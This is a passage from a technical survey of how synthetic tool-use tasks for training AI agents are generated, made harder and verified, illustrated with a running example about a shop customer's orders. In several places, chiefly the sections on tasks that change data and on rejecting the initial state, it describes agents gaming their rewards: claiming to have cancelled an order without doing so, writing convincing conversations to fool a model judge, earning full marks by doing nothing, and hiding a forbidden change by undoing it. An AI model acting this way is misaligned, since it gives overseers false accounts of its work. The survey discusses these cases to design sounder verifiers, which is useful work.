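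*Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check, in which an independent model attempts each question and looks for other valid answers, leaked information and shortcuts past the intended steps. Both checks can find only the interpretations of a question that their models produce.

*SAP* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the guesswork by letting the agent ask the user for missing information. The system replaces a value in the user's message with a vague reference, so "in US dollars" might become "in my currency". The agent should ask which currency that is, and the user supplies it in the next turn. Another variant hides a tool that the agent needs and returns it one turn later. The system then replays the calls and keeps the new version only if the outcome matches the original. This works for conversations, but the agent can't ask the user anything in a task with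 a single message.

### Adding tools and records

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) tests how agents choose among 100 tools, many of them distractors. Some distractors come from unrelated fields, such as payments or security. Others are near-duplicates, such as search_emails and search_email_ids, or tools the agent cannot use yet, such as update_event before it knows the event's number.

A tool from an unrelated field is unlikely to affect the answer, but it also adds little difficulty. Similar tools give the agent better practice but are more likely to change which answer is correct. Suppose the generator adds get_card_rate, which returns the 1.13 dollars per euro that Ruiz's bank charges. An agent that uses it gets 146.90 dollars, which may be the better answer to a question about what she spent. A similar tool can also make the task easier. One that reports each customer's spending net of returns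 would give 130 euros in one call, so the agent would never have to read the order list. A generator could catch both problems by running each similar tool on the task's data before adding it.

TASTE adds decoy records to the starting data, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats, and keeps the reference tool calls and their arguments unchanged. Adding records is safe only if they don't change what those calls return. Adding a customer called Ana Ruis with her own orders would not change Ana Ruiz's total, but it would change the answer to a question about all customers. Adding a second Ana Ruiz would be worse, because find_customer might then return two numbers and the agent would have no way to choose between them.

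TASTE therefore has an agent attempt the harder version, with a shuffled list of the reference calls as hints and some of their arguments blanked out. If the agent fails repeatedly, TASTE tries a milder rewrite, and keeps the plain task if that fails too. On existing airline and retail tasks with known faults, 97% to 100% of the tasks that passed this check were valid.

Those were ordinary tasks, though, not deliberately confusing ones. The hints also make the check less likely to catch ambiguity. If the list contains get_rate and not get_card_rate, the agent will probably use get_rate, even if the question allows either. The researchers did examine by hand the 15 of 278 tasks that no tested agent solved, and found them all valid. They don't report a similar review of tasks that only some agents solved, where a second reading of the question could also explain the failures.

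### COVERT

*Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026) presents COVERT, a system that makes tasks harder through changes that preserve the answer. Before making these changes, it generates a task with its tool calls, outputs and final answer, and checks them in several ways. The tools are synthetic, and a mock environment returns stored outputs during training, so COVERT is not an execution-first generator. Its changes could still apply to a trace from real tools.

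| Change | What the agent faces | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor tools | Several similar tools that do not help | The original calls and answer |
| Indirect or ambiguous requests | Values that it has to work out | The original calls and answer |
| Noisy or reformatted outputs | The result inside a long log, or in another format | The original calls and answer |
| Erroneous outputs | A failure message or incorrect content | A model's judgment of whether the agent noticed |
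| Problematic requests | No suitable tool, no need for one, or a missing argument | A model's judgment of whether the agent answered directly or asked |

The last two of these changes do not strictly preserve the final answer, although the paper's abstract says that they all do. If get_rate returns an error, an agent that still answers 143.00 has made up the rate. The paper's reward rules account for this by using a small language model as the judge in such cases. Nobody has yet systematically compared the model's verdicts with those of people.

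The reward for an attempt τ is

R(τ) = λ_fmt · r_fmt(τ) + λ_cor · r_cor(τ, m)

Here r_fmt is 1 if the tool calls have the right format and 0 otherwise, r_cor measures correctness, m indicates which kind of check the task needs, and the two λs are weights. In a task with several turns, r_cor is the average over the turns in which the agent uses a tool, so an agent that gets two of three such turns right has an r_cor of 2/3.

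The mock environment returns a generic error for any incorrect call, so distractors can't produce a second answer. An agent that called get_card_rate would get an error instead of 1.13. But the agent can also infer from the error that it chose the wrong tool, whereas a real service would often return a plausible number. As with recorded outputs, an agent that solves the task in another valid way may also get an error.

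The changes can produce a request that hardly anyone would write and that tests arithmetic more than tool use. In one published sample, a user wants an editorial plan for an online magazine. The request gives the publishing frequency as the number of distinct real roots of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0, which is three (the roots are 1, 2 and 3). It gives the readers' birth year as the sum of the first 63 positive integers minus 27, or 1989, so the audience is millennials. These puzzles leave the correct tool call unchanged, and the request even ends by listing the calculations the agent needs to do.

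A worse problem is that the stored answer describes a 12-week calendar with 36 posts and eight guest contributions, but the tool output is a maintenance log that contains none of these. Either the real output got lost when COVERT added noise, or the answer never came from the tool's output. An honest agent could make the right tool call and still fail a comparison with this answer. Checking that every figure in the answer follows from the changed output would have caught the mistake.

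The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on COVERT's tasks. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on Toucan's demonstrations, alone and followed by COVERT. The scores are percentages on two benchmarks of tool calling:

| Training | BFCL v3, 7B | BFCL v3, 14B | ACEBench, 7B | ACEBench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.1 | 56.5 | 42.6 | 53.0 |
| COVERT | 57.2 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.3 |
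| Toucan | 57.0 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 48.8 |
| Toucan, then COVERT | 59.1 | 62.1 | 53.9 | 61.8 |

COVERT helps in every comparison, but the comparisons don't isolate the effect of its changes to the tasks. No model was trained on the original tasks without the changes, or with one kind of change left out, so the gains could come from reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks in general.

The results only partly support the paper's claim that scores rose most in the categories that the changes target. The 14B model became 11.9 points better at recognizing requests that none of its tools could serve. But on ACEBench, it gained only 1.8 points in the category that the paper links to noisy and faulty outputs, compared with 15.0 in a category of basic calls. The 7B model gained about equally in both ACEBench categories. Both models scored slightly lower on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. The researchers attribute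 this to the mock environment, which does not simulate data that change over many turns.

### Changes that need a new run

Lengthening the chain of calls usually changes the answer. If the question becomes how much Ruiz and another customer spent together, the generator has to fetch the other customer's orders and compute a new total. DIVE lengthens the chain in every round by running more tools before it rewrites the question. Agent-World lengthens its random walks and makes weak and independent links more likely, so the previous output is less of a hint about the next step. For program-based tasks, it requires more tools, more conditions, and calculations across several databases, and the new program's output becomes the answer.

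More tool calls do not always make a task harder. Adding up ten customers' orders takes longer than adding up one customer's, but the agent only repeats the same steps. When a model proposes changes to a task, *Towards Self-Evolving Benchmarks* (2025) therefore tells it to introduce several distinct obstacles, "not just extra steps". The new task must also have a unique answer that someone else can verify.

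Running the tools again takes more work than rewriting the question, but it can be safer because the new answer comes from the calls that the new task requires. Making the question vaguer keeps the old answer, but other answers may then also be correct.

### How hard the finished tasks are

TASTE most clearly measures how much wording and decoys add to difficulty, because its plain and harder tasks share the same reference calls. Two agents' success rates on airline and retail tasks were 36–55% lower on the harder versions. The researchers also adapted the method to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps. Four models solved 84–86% of 50 plain tasks and 50–60% of the harder ones. The researchers had used two of these models while making the tasks harder, but the other two models' success rates also fell, by 24 and 30 percentage points.

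A task's difficulty also depends on its solution. On TASTE's customer-service tasks, agents scored 13–20 points lower on tasks with long reference solutions than on those with short ones. In the airline and retail domains, they scored 16–31 points lower when more of the solution's calls changed data.

For its sample of 50 synthetic tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* also gives the scores of two other models and the results of repeated attempts, all from late 2025:

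| Model | One attempt | Two attempts | Four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, used to make the tasks | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% | 65% | 74% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 62% | 75% | 82% |

These figures depend on the models tested, and newer models would presumably do better. With only 50 tasks, the figures could be off by 10 points or more. Within four attempts, GPT-5 found solutions that the verification function accepted for about four-fifths of the tasks, so most of them were hard but possible.

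The model could write tasks it seldom solved because it added the conditions gradually while writing but faced them all at once while solving.

*Agent-World*, published in April 2026, had ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro attempt its tasks ten times each. The model solved most tasks only once, never solved some, and solved a few in all ten attempts. The paper's text does not give the percentages.

This result is hard to reconcile with *Agent-World*'s filter, which keeps a task only if an agent succeeds in at least two of five attempts. A task that an agent solves one time in ten would pass that filter only about 8% of the time, so such tasks should be rare in the final set unless nearly all the drafts were very hard or the agent used for filtering was much better at them. The filter may also have been applied before the tasks were made harder. The paper describes the steps in that order and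 does not say whether the harder versions had to pass the filter again.

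## What the method guarantees and where it can fail

Making a task harder while keeping its answer only works if the answer was right to begin with. Chen and colleagues argue that DIVE's tasks are executable and verifiable "by construction", meaning that the order of the work ensures both properties and nobody has to check them afterwards. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The evidence consists of real calls to the tools in the task's toolset, and repeating a call gives the same output.
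2. The question combines only pieces of this evidence.
3. Therefore, some of the recorded calls solve the question with the tools the agent has.
4. The reference answer comes from the outputs of these calls.
5. Therefore, an agent's result can be checked deterministically against the reference answer.

Lines 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and lines 3 and 5 follow from them. When the premises hold for the Ruiz question, the calls to find_customer, list_orders and get_rate return everything the agent needs, and 143.00 follows from their outputs. *ToolLLM* could not offer this guarantee.

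But the argument shows only that a solution exists and that there is a stored answer to compare with. A good training task needs more than that. Five properties are easy to confuse:

| Property | What it means for the Ruiz question | Does the argument establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| A solution exists | Some sequence of calls returns her orders and the exchange rate | Yes |
| An agent can find the solution | The question contains her name, which leads to C17 | No |
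| The answer is unique | No other amount fits the question | No |
| The answer is correct | 143.00 leaves out the order she returned | Only if the generator derives it without a mistake |
| The task needs the tools | A model cannot know the amount without looking it up | No |

"Deterministically" is also too strong for DIVE's own check, in which two language models compare each result with the reference answer and both must accept it. In an audit of 200 samples, people agreed with the models every time. This is good evidence that the models apply the reference answers properly, but it does not show that the reference answers are right.

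### Wrong answers from real tool outputs

The generator can make a mistake even when every tool works. Suppose it receives the three orders and the rate, overlooks the return, and stores 190 × 1.10 = 209.00. This wrong total is still consistent with DIVE's instruction to use only actual tool results, because the tools did return 40, 60, 90 and 1.10. DIVE also prompts the generator to explain how the evidence supports the answer, which might expose the mistake, but no step in the loop recalculates the answer.

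Chen and colleagues did not audit the reference answers, and audits of other synthetic tasks give very different error rates. In *Agent-R²* (2026), which makes office tasks from real sources, people checked the grading criteria for 100 tasks and found wrong numbers in only two criteria, about 0.2% of the total. In *X-Coder* (2026), the reference solutions were wrong for 12.7% of 150 programming tasks, even after two kinds of verification. Most of the faulty test results in that audit had a single cause that a simple filter could remove.

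The collector can also stop reading too early. Suppose list_orders shows two orders per page, and the collector reads only the first, which lists the 40-euro order and the returned 60-euro order. The generator asks how much Ruiz spent and stores 40 × 1.10 = 44.00. The calculation is correct and uses real outputs, but an agent that opens the second page will find the 90-euro order and answer 143.00.

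This case subtly breaks the premise that the question uses only the evidence. One output is enough to show that Ruiz placed an order for 40 euros, but a total, a count or a maximum requires evidence that includes every relevant record, and the first page doesn't show that nothing is missing. DIVE's published samples contain many such claims. The medical sample asks which of several drugs has the most brand names, and the finance sample asks for the fund holding with the highest market value. The collector has at most 18 steps over three rounds, so it may be unable to read a long list to the end. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* describes a review for answers that are sets of items, which checks whether each item belongs and whether the search covered everything it should have.

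Facts that come from the collector's training are harder to spot. Suppose the collector never calls get_rate, but uses a rate of 1.08 from its training and calls a calculator tool with (40 + 90) × 1.08, which returns 140.40. No tool returned 1.08, and the shop's rate is 1.10, so the answer is wrong. Yet on a loose reading every premise holds, because the call is real, it gives the same result every time, and the generator can copy the answer straight from the output.

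DIVE reduces this risk by adding only the calls and their outputs to the evidence, not the collector's reasoning. A remembered value can still enter the evidence as an argument to a call, and the generator can add a remembered fact, such as the year a company was founded. If the fact is true, the answer may be right, but no recorded call shows that the agent's tools can supply that fact.

### Faults that remain when every premise holds

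Suppose the shop has a second customer called Ana Ruiz, C58, who kept one order for 75 euros. The collector happened to follow C17, so the tool outputs fully support 143.00, but 75 × 1.10 = 82.50 also answers the question.

*FORT-Searcher* (2026), on generating search tasks, provides notation for this difference. Let C_q be the constraints in question q, Ans(C_q) the set of answers that satisfy them, and y* the reference answer. DIVE's argument supports only

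y* ∈ Ans(C_q)

which means that the reference answer is one of those that fit. A unique answer requires

Ans(C_q) = {y*}

When two customers have the same name, Ans(C_q) contains both 143.00 and 82.50. The recorded calls can't rule out 82.50 because the collector never looked at the other customer's orders.

Ruling out other answers is easier for someone who controls all the data. *AvalancheBench* (2026) generates its data from a written specification and separately checks whether the specification leads to the reference answer and whether it allows any other. *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated business software, requires a customer to have exactly one contract if a question refers to "the contract". A generator that uses live web search has no complete list of candidate answers to check.

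DIVE's questions often avoid ambiguity by including many clues, which can make a task easier than it looks. The medical sample asks for a drug with a certain mechanism, a certain contraindication and the UNII code 6C282481IP. A UNII code identifies a single ingredient, so this clue alone leads to ertugliflozin, and an agent can ignore the others until a later part of the question depends on them. *FORT-Searcher* points out that a solver needs evidence only for enough clues to determine the answer. *Glasseek* (2026) deliberately leaves many individual clues vague, but requires that all the clues in the final question together identify one target.

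An agent may also be unable to find a solution that exists. Suppose the generator makes the question less direct by replacing Ruiz's name with "the customer who returned a 60-euro order". The recorded calls still work, but the agent lacks the inputs to make them. It needs a name to call find_customer and a customer number to call list_orders, and no tool searches returns. The generator may not detect the problem because its evidence includes C17.

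*FORT-Searcher* allows a query θ only if

Const(θ) ⊆ K(h)

where Const(θ) is the set of values the query needs, and K(h) is the set of values available from the question and earlier results. At the start, K(h) contains the 60-euro return and the two currencies. The agent can therefore call get_rate, but not list_orders, because C17 is missing.

Questions that hide a name are especially prone to this. The collector often starts with a name and looks up facts about it. The agent has to work out the name from those facts, which may require a tool the collector never needed. DIVE's question about the unnamed Stanford computer scientist took 50 tool calls, compared with 11 for the average demonstration. The agent may have searched for someone who fit, or it may have recognized the description from training and used the tools only to confirm it.

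SyntheticAgentTraceQA has a related problem. If no earlier output supplies an argument, the system picks a value, and an agent can reproduce the call only if the question mentions that value. But Ouajdi and colleagues deliberately leave their challenging questions underspecified. After training on their tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model answered 86% of test questions but matched only 8% of the numbers in the reference answers. The model's small size and the requirement that numbers appear in the same order as in the reference may partly explain the low match rate, but missing information in the questions could also contribute.

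Even a question with a unique and correct answer may not need tools. If list_orders shows that Ruiz paid in euros, the generator could ask which currency shops in Madrid use, and almost any model would know. To filter out such questions, *OpenVisTool* (2026), which makes tasks about images, has a small model attempt each question four times without tools and keeps the question if the model succeeds at most twice. A larger model may still know the answers to many of the remaining questions, so whether a task needs tools depends partly on which model attempts it.

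### What programs and provenance rules can secure

Solution programs fix part of this. The program does the arithmetic, so the answer is more likely to be correct. If it can use only the agent's tools, it also gives stronger evidence that the task can be solved with them. A program can loop through every page of orders, so it won't miss the 90-euro one.

For its solver-based tasks, *AgentOmnia* also ties the wording to the calculation by tracing every constraint and goal to an input field of the solver and filling in the actual values. A language model still has to express the constraints in ordinary business terms, but it has less room to change the problem.

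Rules about where arguments can come from deal with remembered facts and missing values. Dong and colleagues' rule would reject the calculator call because no permitted source supplies 1.08, but it would still allow a hidden value like the discount code SPRING10. Tian and colleagues close this gap by labelling each argument with its source. A value from the initial state has to reach the agent through the user's message or a call that reads the data. The labels also determine which values the message must mention. For the Ruiz task, these would include her name, so the model that writes the message could not replace it with a vague description. The system allows vague references to values from earlier in the conversation, and a validator checks that they are unambiguous.

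None of this ensures that the task has only one correct answer. A program that looks up Ana Ruiz and takes the first match will run without errors even if the shop has two customers by that name. It also doesn't ensure that the task needs the tools, since that depends on what a model already knows. When a language model writes the question, no generator guarantees either property by construction, and the question may also ask for something other than what the program computes. In the audit of *Agent-R²*, 14 of 100 questions only partly matched the workflow behind them. Some, for instance, asked for a simpler analysis, and others left out an important cross-check.

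### When the question, data and check describe different states

When a task changes data, a verifier usually has to inspect the final state, and that verifier can be inconsistent with the rest of the task. *FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) studies this problem in tasks for agents that use the command line. Each task has an instruction, an environment with files and programs, a solution program and a verifier. If a model writes these parts from different assumptions, the instruction may mention a file that does not exist, or the verifier may test for a state that the task cannot produce. In the shop, the cancellation tool might set an order's status to "cancelled" while the verifier looks for "canceled".

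FACET therefore builds the environment first and repairs it until it starts properly. A model then inspects the actual files and settings and writes the instruction, followed by the solution. FACET runs the solution, and the model writes the verifier last, after seeing the final state. The system accepts a task if

B(E) ∧ ¬ν(e₀) ∧ (e_T ≠ ⊥) ∧ ν(e_T)

Here B(E) means that the environment E builds successfully, e₀ is its initial state, e_T is its state after the solution has run, ⊥ stands for a failed run, and ν is the verifier's verdict. The environment has to build, the solution has to run, and the verifier has to reject the initial state and accept the state after the solution has run.

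This formula does not include the instruction. If the instruction is to cancel Ruiz's first order, but the solution cancels her last one and the verifier checks for the last order's cancellation, the task passes. FACET has a model compare outlines of the instruction and the solution beforehand, but this check relies on the model's judgment rather than on execution.

Of the 7,446 tasks that reached this test, 38% passed at first, and repairs raised the share to 82%. Building a real environment first did not prevent most of the inconsistencies, but running the parts together exposed many of them.

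Shi and colleagues also compared three orders of writing, using the same 100 scenarios:

| Order of writing | Valid before repairs | Share of failures caused by parts that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, solution, verifier | 46 of 99 | 37.7% |
| Instruction, verifier, solution | 22 of 91 | 56.5% |
| All three at once | 36 of 96 | 13.3% |

They conclude that writing the solution before the verifier improves the agreement between the two. Among the 88 scenarios that reached the test under every order, this order succeeded in 29 where the verifier-first order failed, and failed in nine where the verifier-first order succeeded (p = 0.0017). Its lead over writing everything at once could be due to chance (27 cases against 18, p = 0.233). However, the test measures whether the parts agree, not whether they are right, and a verifier written after the solution can copy its mistakes.

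DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results on the finished tasks are also hard to interpret. It passed 89.4% of the individual checks but only 20.9% of the tasks, which have about 23 checks each. In 54% of its failures, it missed one or two checks. After inspecting examples, Shi and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the agent overlooking small requirements. But the totals would look the same if the verifiers tested for things the instructions never mention.

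### Whether query-first tasks are worse

A defender of execution-first generation can argue that these faults are rarer than those of query-first tasks and easier to filter out. The second claim is convincing for some of them. If a reviewer suspects that 209.00 is wrong, they can recalculate it from the stored outputs. For a query-first task with no known solution, the reviewer has to search for one, and failing to find it is only weak evidence that none exists. Checking that an answer is unique is no easier with execution-first generation, because finding a second Ana Ruiz takes a new search with either method.

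The evidence on how often faults occur is weaker. *ToolGrad* (Zhou, Uehara and colleagues, 2025) compares the two orders using tools from the *ToolLLM* collection. Its answer-first system, which runs tools and then writes the request, had a pass rate of 99.8%, compared with 63.8% for the query-first search method from *ToolLLM*. Its solutions were also longer, averaging 3.4 tool uses instead of 2.1. Both methods needed about 64 model calls. If that is the average per attempt, the answer-first system used about 64 calls per successful task and the query-first one used about 101.

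But the pass rates measure different things. The query-first method passes when an agent solves an existing request, while Zhou and colleagues' system passes when it builds a working chain of calls, before a model writes a request to fit. The system's 99.8% pass rate therefore mainly shows that it rarely fails to find working tools. It doesn't show whether the request has a unique answer or whether the written response is correct.

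*TaskCraft*'s test with GPT-4.1 is a fairer comparison because tasks written with and without the tool output had to pass the same check. Tasks written with the output passed more than twice as often, but more than half of them still failed.

Query-first generation can also improve if the model checks its assumptions about the environment. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) generate tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. For part of their data, a model proposes a goal together with five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a certain file exists. Before any agent attempts the task, the model checks each condition against the screen and the setup records, and proposes a new goal if any condition fails. In the shop, a condition like "Is there a customer called Maria Keller?" would catch an invented name. These checks can show that the necessary files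 and programs exist, but they can't show that the task has a solution, and they don't supply a reference answer.

With enough filtering, a synthetic task set can have few flawed examples. In *QUEST* (2026), which trains agents for research tasks, people inspected 200 examples from the final training data. More than 95% met each criterion, including whether the question was clear and solvable and whether the final answer was correct. Inspecting a single example could take over an hour.

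DIVE relies on automatic filtering. For its demonstrations, a teacher model attempted 114,000 tasks, and Chen and colleagues kept 48,000 successful traces. A task with a wrong reference answer passes this filter only if the teacher makes the same mistake, so the filter probably removes most wrong answers, along with many good tasks that were too hard for the teacher. For reinforcement learning, they kept the 3,200 of 38,000 tasks that the model solved in one to five of eight attempts. This filter offers less protection against wrong answers. If the stored answer is 209.00, which wrongly counts the returned order, and the model makes the same mistake in three of eight attempts, DIVE keeps the task because it appears to have the right difficulty.

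## Comparing results with the reference, and testing the verifier

Even when the reference answer is right, a verifier can give the wrong verdict. Suppose three agents work out what Ana Ruiz spent and answer "143", "$143.00" and "about 143 dollars". The reference answer is 143.00. Whether the agents pass depends on how the verifier makes the comparison:

| Form of comparison | "143" | "$143.00" | "about 143 dollars" |
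|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the text "143.00" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Number field, tolerance of half a cent | Pass | Pass if the program strips the dollar sign | Fail |
| Final state of the database | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Script that searches the answer for "143" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Written criteria, scored by a model | Pass | Pass | Probably pass |
| Model judge with evidence from code | Pass | Pass | Probably pass |

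Exact matching marks all three agents wrong, although none of them made a mistake. A program can remove currency signs and trailing zeros before comparing, but it will still reject correct answers in formats that nobody anticipated.

A number field avoids most of this. The agent submits a value x, and the verifier accepts it if |x − 143.00| ≤ t, where t is the tolerance. A tolerance of half a cent allows for rounding. A wide tolerance is risky when the answer is a sum of money. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the verifiers of six benchmarks, including MCP-Atlas, where a model judge may accept numbers up to 5% off. With a reference of 143.00, that tolerance would accept anything from 135.85 to 150.15, including 140.40 (using an exchange rate from the agent's training data), 145.60 (using next month's rate) and 146.90 (using the bank's card rate).

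Comparing database states does not distinguish these answers, because looking up orders does not change the database. An agent that answered 209.00, or gave no answer, would also pass.

An assertion script is a short program of individual checks, and its verdict depends on how each check is written. A search for "143" also accepts the wrong answer "143 euros", while a search for "143.00" accepts only the second agent's answer.

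A model that scores the answer against written criteria handles unexpected wording best. Two runs of the same model could still score "about 143 dollars" differently. That answer would satisfy someone who wants a rough figure, but the agent might have calculated 142.60 and rounded it.

### A model judge with evidence from code

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a program and an LLM judge together to verify results. Their system, Agent World Model, has 1,000 synthetic environments and 10,000 tasks. After each attempt, a program compares the database with its state before the attempt and extracts the relevant changes. GPT-5 then reads these changes and the agent's trace, and classifies the attempt as completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error. The reward is 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partially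 completed one and 0 for either kind of error.

They argue that code alone is too brittle. A tool may time out or update only part of the data, and a fixed check will then misjudge the attempt. To test this, they trained models of three sizes with each kind of verifier. The scores are percentages on two benchmarks of tool use:

| Benchmark and model size | Judge alone | Code alone | Judge with code |
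|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3, 4B | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| BFCL v3, 8B | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| BFCL v3, 14B | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench, 4B | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench, 8B | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench, 14B | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |

The combination of code and judge clearly performed best. Wang and colleagues add that code alone improved on the judge alone, but it did so in only four of their 12 comparisons, which also cover a third benchmark and a second τ²-bench measure. Some of the combination's lead over code alone may come from partial credit, because the code-only verifier rewarded only complete success.

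The case against code also depends on how sound the environments are. Two language models reviewed 100 of these environments and reported bugs in 74% and 83% of them, though the bugs blocked only 12–14% of tasks. Agent World Model writes its tasks before it builds the databases and tools, and has no reference solution to run against the checks. An execution-first generator can use its reference solution to find and repair many brittle checks before training starts.

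### Tasks that change data

Suppose the task is to cancel Ana Ruiz's latest order, the one for 90 euros. An agent can write "I have cancelled the order" without cancelling anything, and only the database will show the difference. Zeng and colleagues warn that an agent whose reward comes from a model judge may learn to write convincing conversations instead of making the change. Their system, LOGIGEN, stores a target state with each task and passes an attempt only if

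s_final = s_target

where s_final is the state of the database after the attempt.

Zhang and colleagues show how a conversation can lead even a program to pass a run it should fail. In a banking task, the agent has to verify a customer's identity, which creates a record in the database. The researchers took a successful run and removed the call that creates this record, along with its result, but kept the conversation in which the customer gave a date of birth. One machine-written verifier accepted either a record or a conversation of this kind, so it passed the altered run. Another required the record and failed the run. Veritas, their system for writing verifiers, therefore has a rule that the conversation cannot override the database when the database can determine the answer.

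The final state of the database doesn't show how the agent reached it. If the shop forbids cancelling shipped orders, an agent might cancel one, notice the mistake and reinstate it, leaving data that look correct. Zeng and colleagues prevent this by writing the rules as database triggers, which run whenever data change and reject forbidden changes. Triggers can't enforce a rule about conversation, such as asking the customer to confirm first, unless the confirmation also leaves a record.

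Exact equality can also be too strict, because no agent will reproduce details such as the time of a cancellation. In Davinci-Tool, the function φ removes these details before the comparison.

A verifier that required the reference sequence of calls would fail many more correct attempts. For the Ruiz question, get_rate can come before, between or after the other two calls, and a verifier that expects one exact sequence rejects two of these three possibilities. It also rejects an attempt that lists the orders twice to be sure. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers for tasks that span several services, and solutions with reordered queries kept full credit as long as the queries returned the same results. Zhang and colleagues added harmless calls to the reference solutions of τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and no task's verifier rejected the modified solutions.

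Sometimes the order does matter. In ToolSpace, Dong and colleagues give each task three sets of assertions:

V = V_state ∪ V_trace ∪ V_out

V_state checks the final state, V_trace checks key snapshots along the way, and V_out checks for required fields in the results. Suppose an agent must cancel Ruiz's latest order, email her a confirmation and report the dollar cost of her remaining order. V_state would check that the 90-euro order is cancelled, V_trace would check that it was already cancelled when the email went out, and V_out would check that the reported total is 40 × 1.10 = 44.00.

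V_trace checks data rather than calls, so extra lookups don't affect its result, but it can still reject a valid solution. If the task is to cancel two orders and the reference solution starts with the cheaper one, it produces a snapshot in which only that order is cancelled. An agent that starts with the other order never produces this snapshot. The assertions should therefore cover only the intermediate states that the task requires.

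### What false acceptances and false rejections cost

The two kinds of error have different effects on a set of demonstrations. Let p be the share of attempts in which the teacher model gets the right result, a the share of wrong results that the verifier accepts, and b the share of correct results that it rejects. The share of accepted demonstrations that are wrong is then

(1 − p)a / ((1 − p)a + p(1 − b))

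If a and b are both 10% and the teacher is right 80% of the time, 2.7% of the accepted demonstrations are wrong. If the teacher is right only 20% of the time, 31% are wrong. The same verifier's acceptances are therefore much less reliable on hard tasks, where the teacher succeeds less often.

False rejections mainly waste good demonstrations, which matters less if the teacher can produce more. They do more harm when they follow a pattern. A verifier that passes only solutions resembling the reference will fill the training data with that one approach.

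### Replaying the solution

A generator with a working solution can produce results known to be right or wrong, then test whether the verifier classifies them correctly. Most of these tests need no language model, so running them on every task takes little compute.

Replay comes first, because without one result that is known to be right, the later tests mean little. Yu and colleagues reset every environment in the task to its initial state, run the reference actions A* again and require both the same results as before and

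Pass(A*) = ∏ c(O, s_T) = 1

Each c is a verification rule that returns 1 or 0, O is the list of tool outputs, and s_T is the final state. Since the formula multiplies the rules' results, the task fails if any rule returns 0.

A failed replay doesn't show which part is at fault. Zhang and colleagues ran the reference solutions of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in their own setup. Of 66 solutions, 22 failed the benchmark's tests, 10 produced no verdict, and one environment did not build. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to the setup, not the verifiers. Developers of training tasks should therefore replay solutions on the machines that will run the agents, since a task can work where it was generated and fail elsewhere.

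### Rejecting the untouched initial state

Next, the verifier must fail an agent that does nothing. For a task that changes data, the test runs the verifier on the initial state. For a question, it submits an empty answer.

τ²-bench shows why this is worth the trouble. In 24 of the 146 tasks that Zhang and colleagues examined, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, often because the right response is to refuse a request. An agent that does nothing leaves the same data. On 23 of these tasks the verifier checks nothing else, so the idle agent gets full marks.

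Davinci-Tool compares states, so doing nothing fails only if φ(s₀) ≠ φ(s), where s₀ is the initial state and s is the state after the exploration. If the exploration only read data, or if φ removed the only detail that changed, the two sides are equal and doing nothing would pass. The request then also needs a check on the answer.

Yu and colleagues also build this idea into the reward. Its main term is 0.85(P_T − P₀), where P_T is the weighted share of checks that pass at the end and P₀ is the weighted share that pass at the start. If one of four equally weighted checks passes at the start and three pass at the end, the agent earns 0.85 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.425 from this term. An agent that does nothing earns 0 from it.

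### What SynthAPI's two conditions miss

SynthAPI, the generator in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, accepts a task if

v(Db⁰) = 0 and v(Exec(π\*, Db⁰)) = 1

Here v is the verifier's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), Db⁰ the initial database and π\* the solution program. These conditions rule out verifiers that accept everything and verifiers that reject everything, but they leave a lot of room in between. For "Cancel Ana Ruiz's latest order", all four of these verifiers satisfy them:

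| What the verifier requires | Agent cancels the 40-euro order instead | Agent cancels both orders | Agent cancels the right order, a minute later than the solution did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some order is cancelled | Accepts wrongly | Accepts wrongly | Accepts |
| The 90-euro order is cancelled | Rejects | Accepts wrongly | Accepts |
| The 90-euro order is cancelled, and no other order has changed | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
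| The database is identical to the solution's, including times | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects wrongly |

Only the third verifier is right in every case, and the two conditions aren't enough to identify it. Like FACET's formula, they don't take the instruction into account, so they can't detect an error when the solution and the verifier are based on the same misreading of it.

SynthAPI's reuse of a task with new starting databases is a partial remedy. A verifier that looks for one particular order number may pass with the first database and fail with the second, where Ruiz's latest order has a different number. This helps only if each new database has to meet both conditions, and it wouldn't expose any of the verifiers in the table that accept too much.

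The system has one deliberate source of false rejections. Its verifier runs only when the agent calls complete_task, so an agent fails if it cancels the right order but reaches the 32-step limit without making that call.

### Altered and cut-short solutions

Distinguishing the four verifiers requires testing them on results that are almost right. Yu and colleagues construct negative cases by leaving out an operation or entering a wrong value, and check that their rules reject these cases. In a later test on part of a sample of 100 finished tasks, no solution that skipped a required operation received a full score. They don't say how many tasks they tested this way, and an omitted step is easier to catch than an unwanted extra one, such as cancelling a second order.

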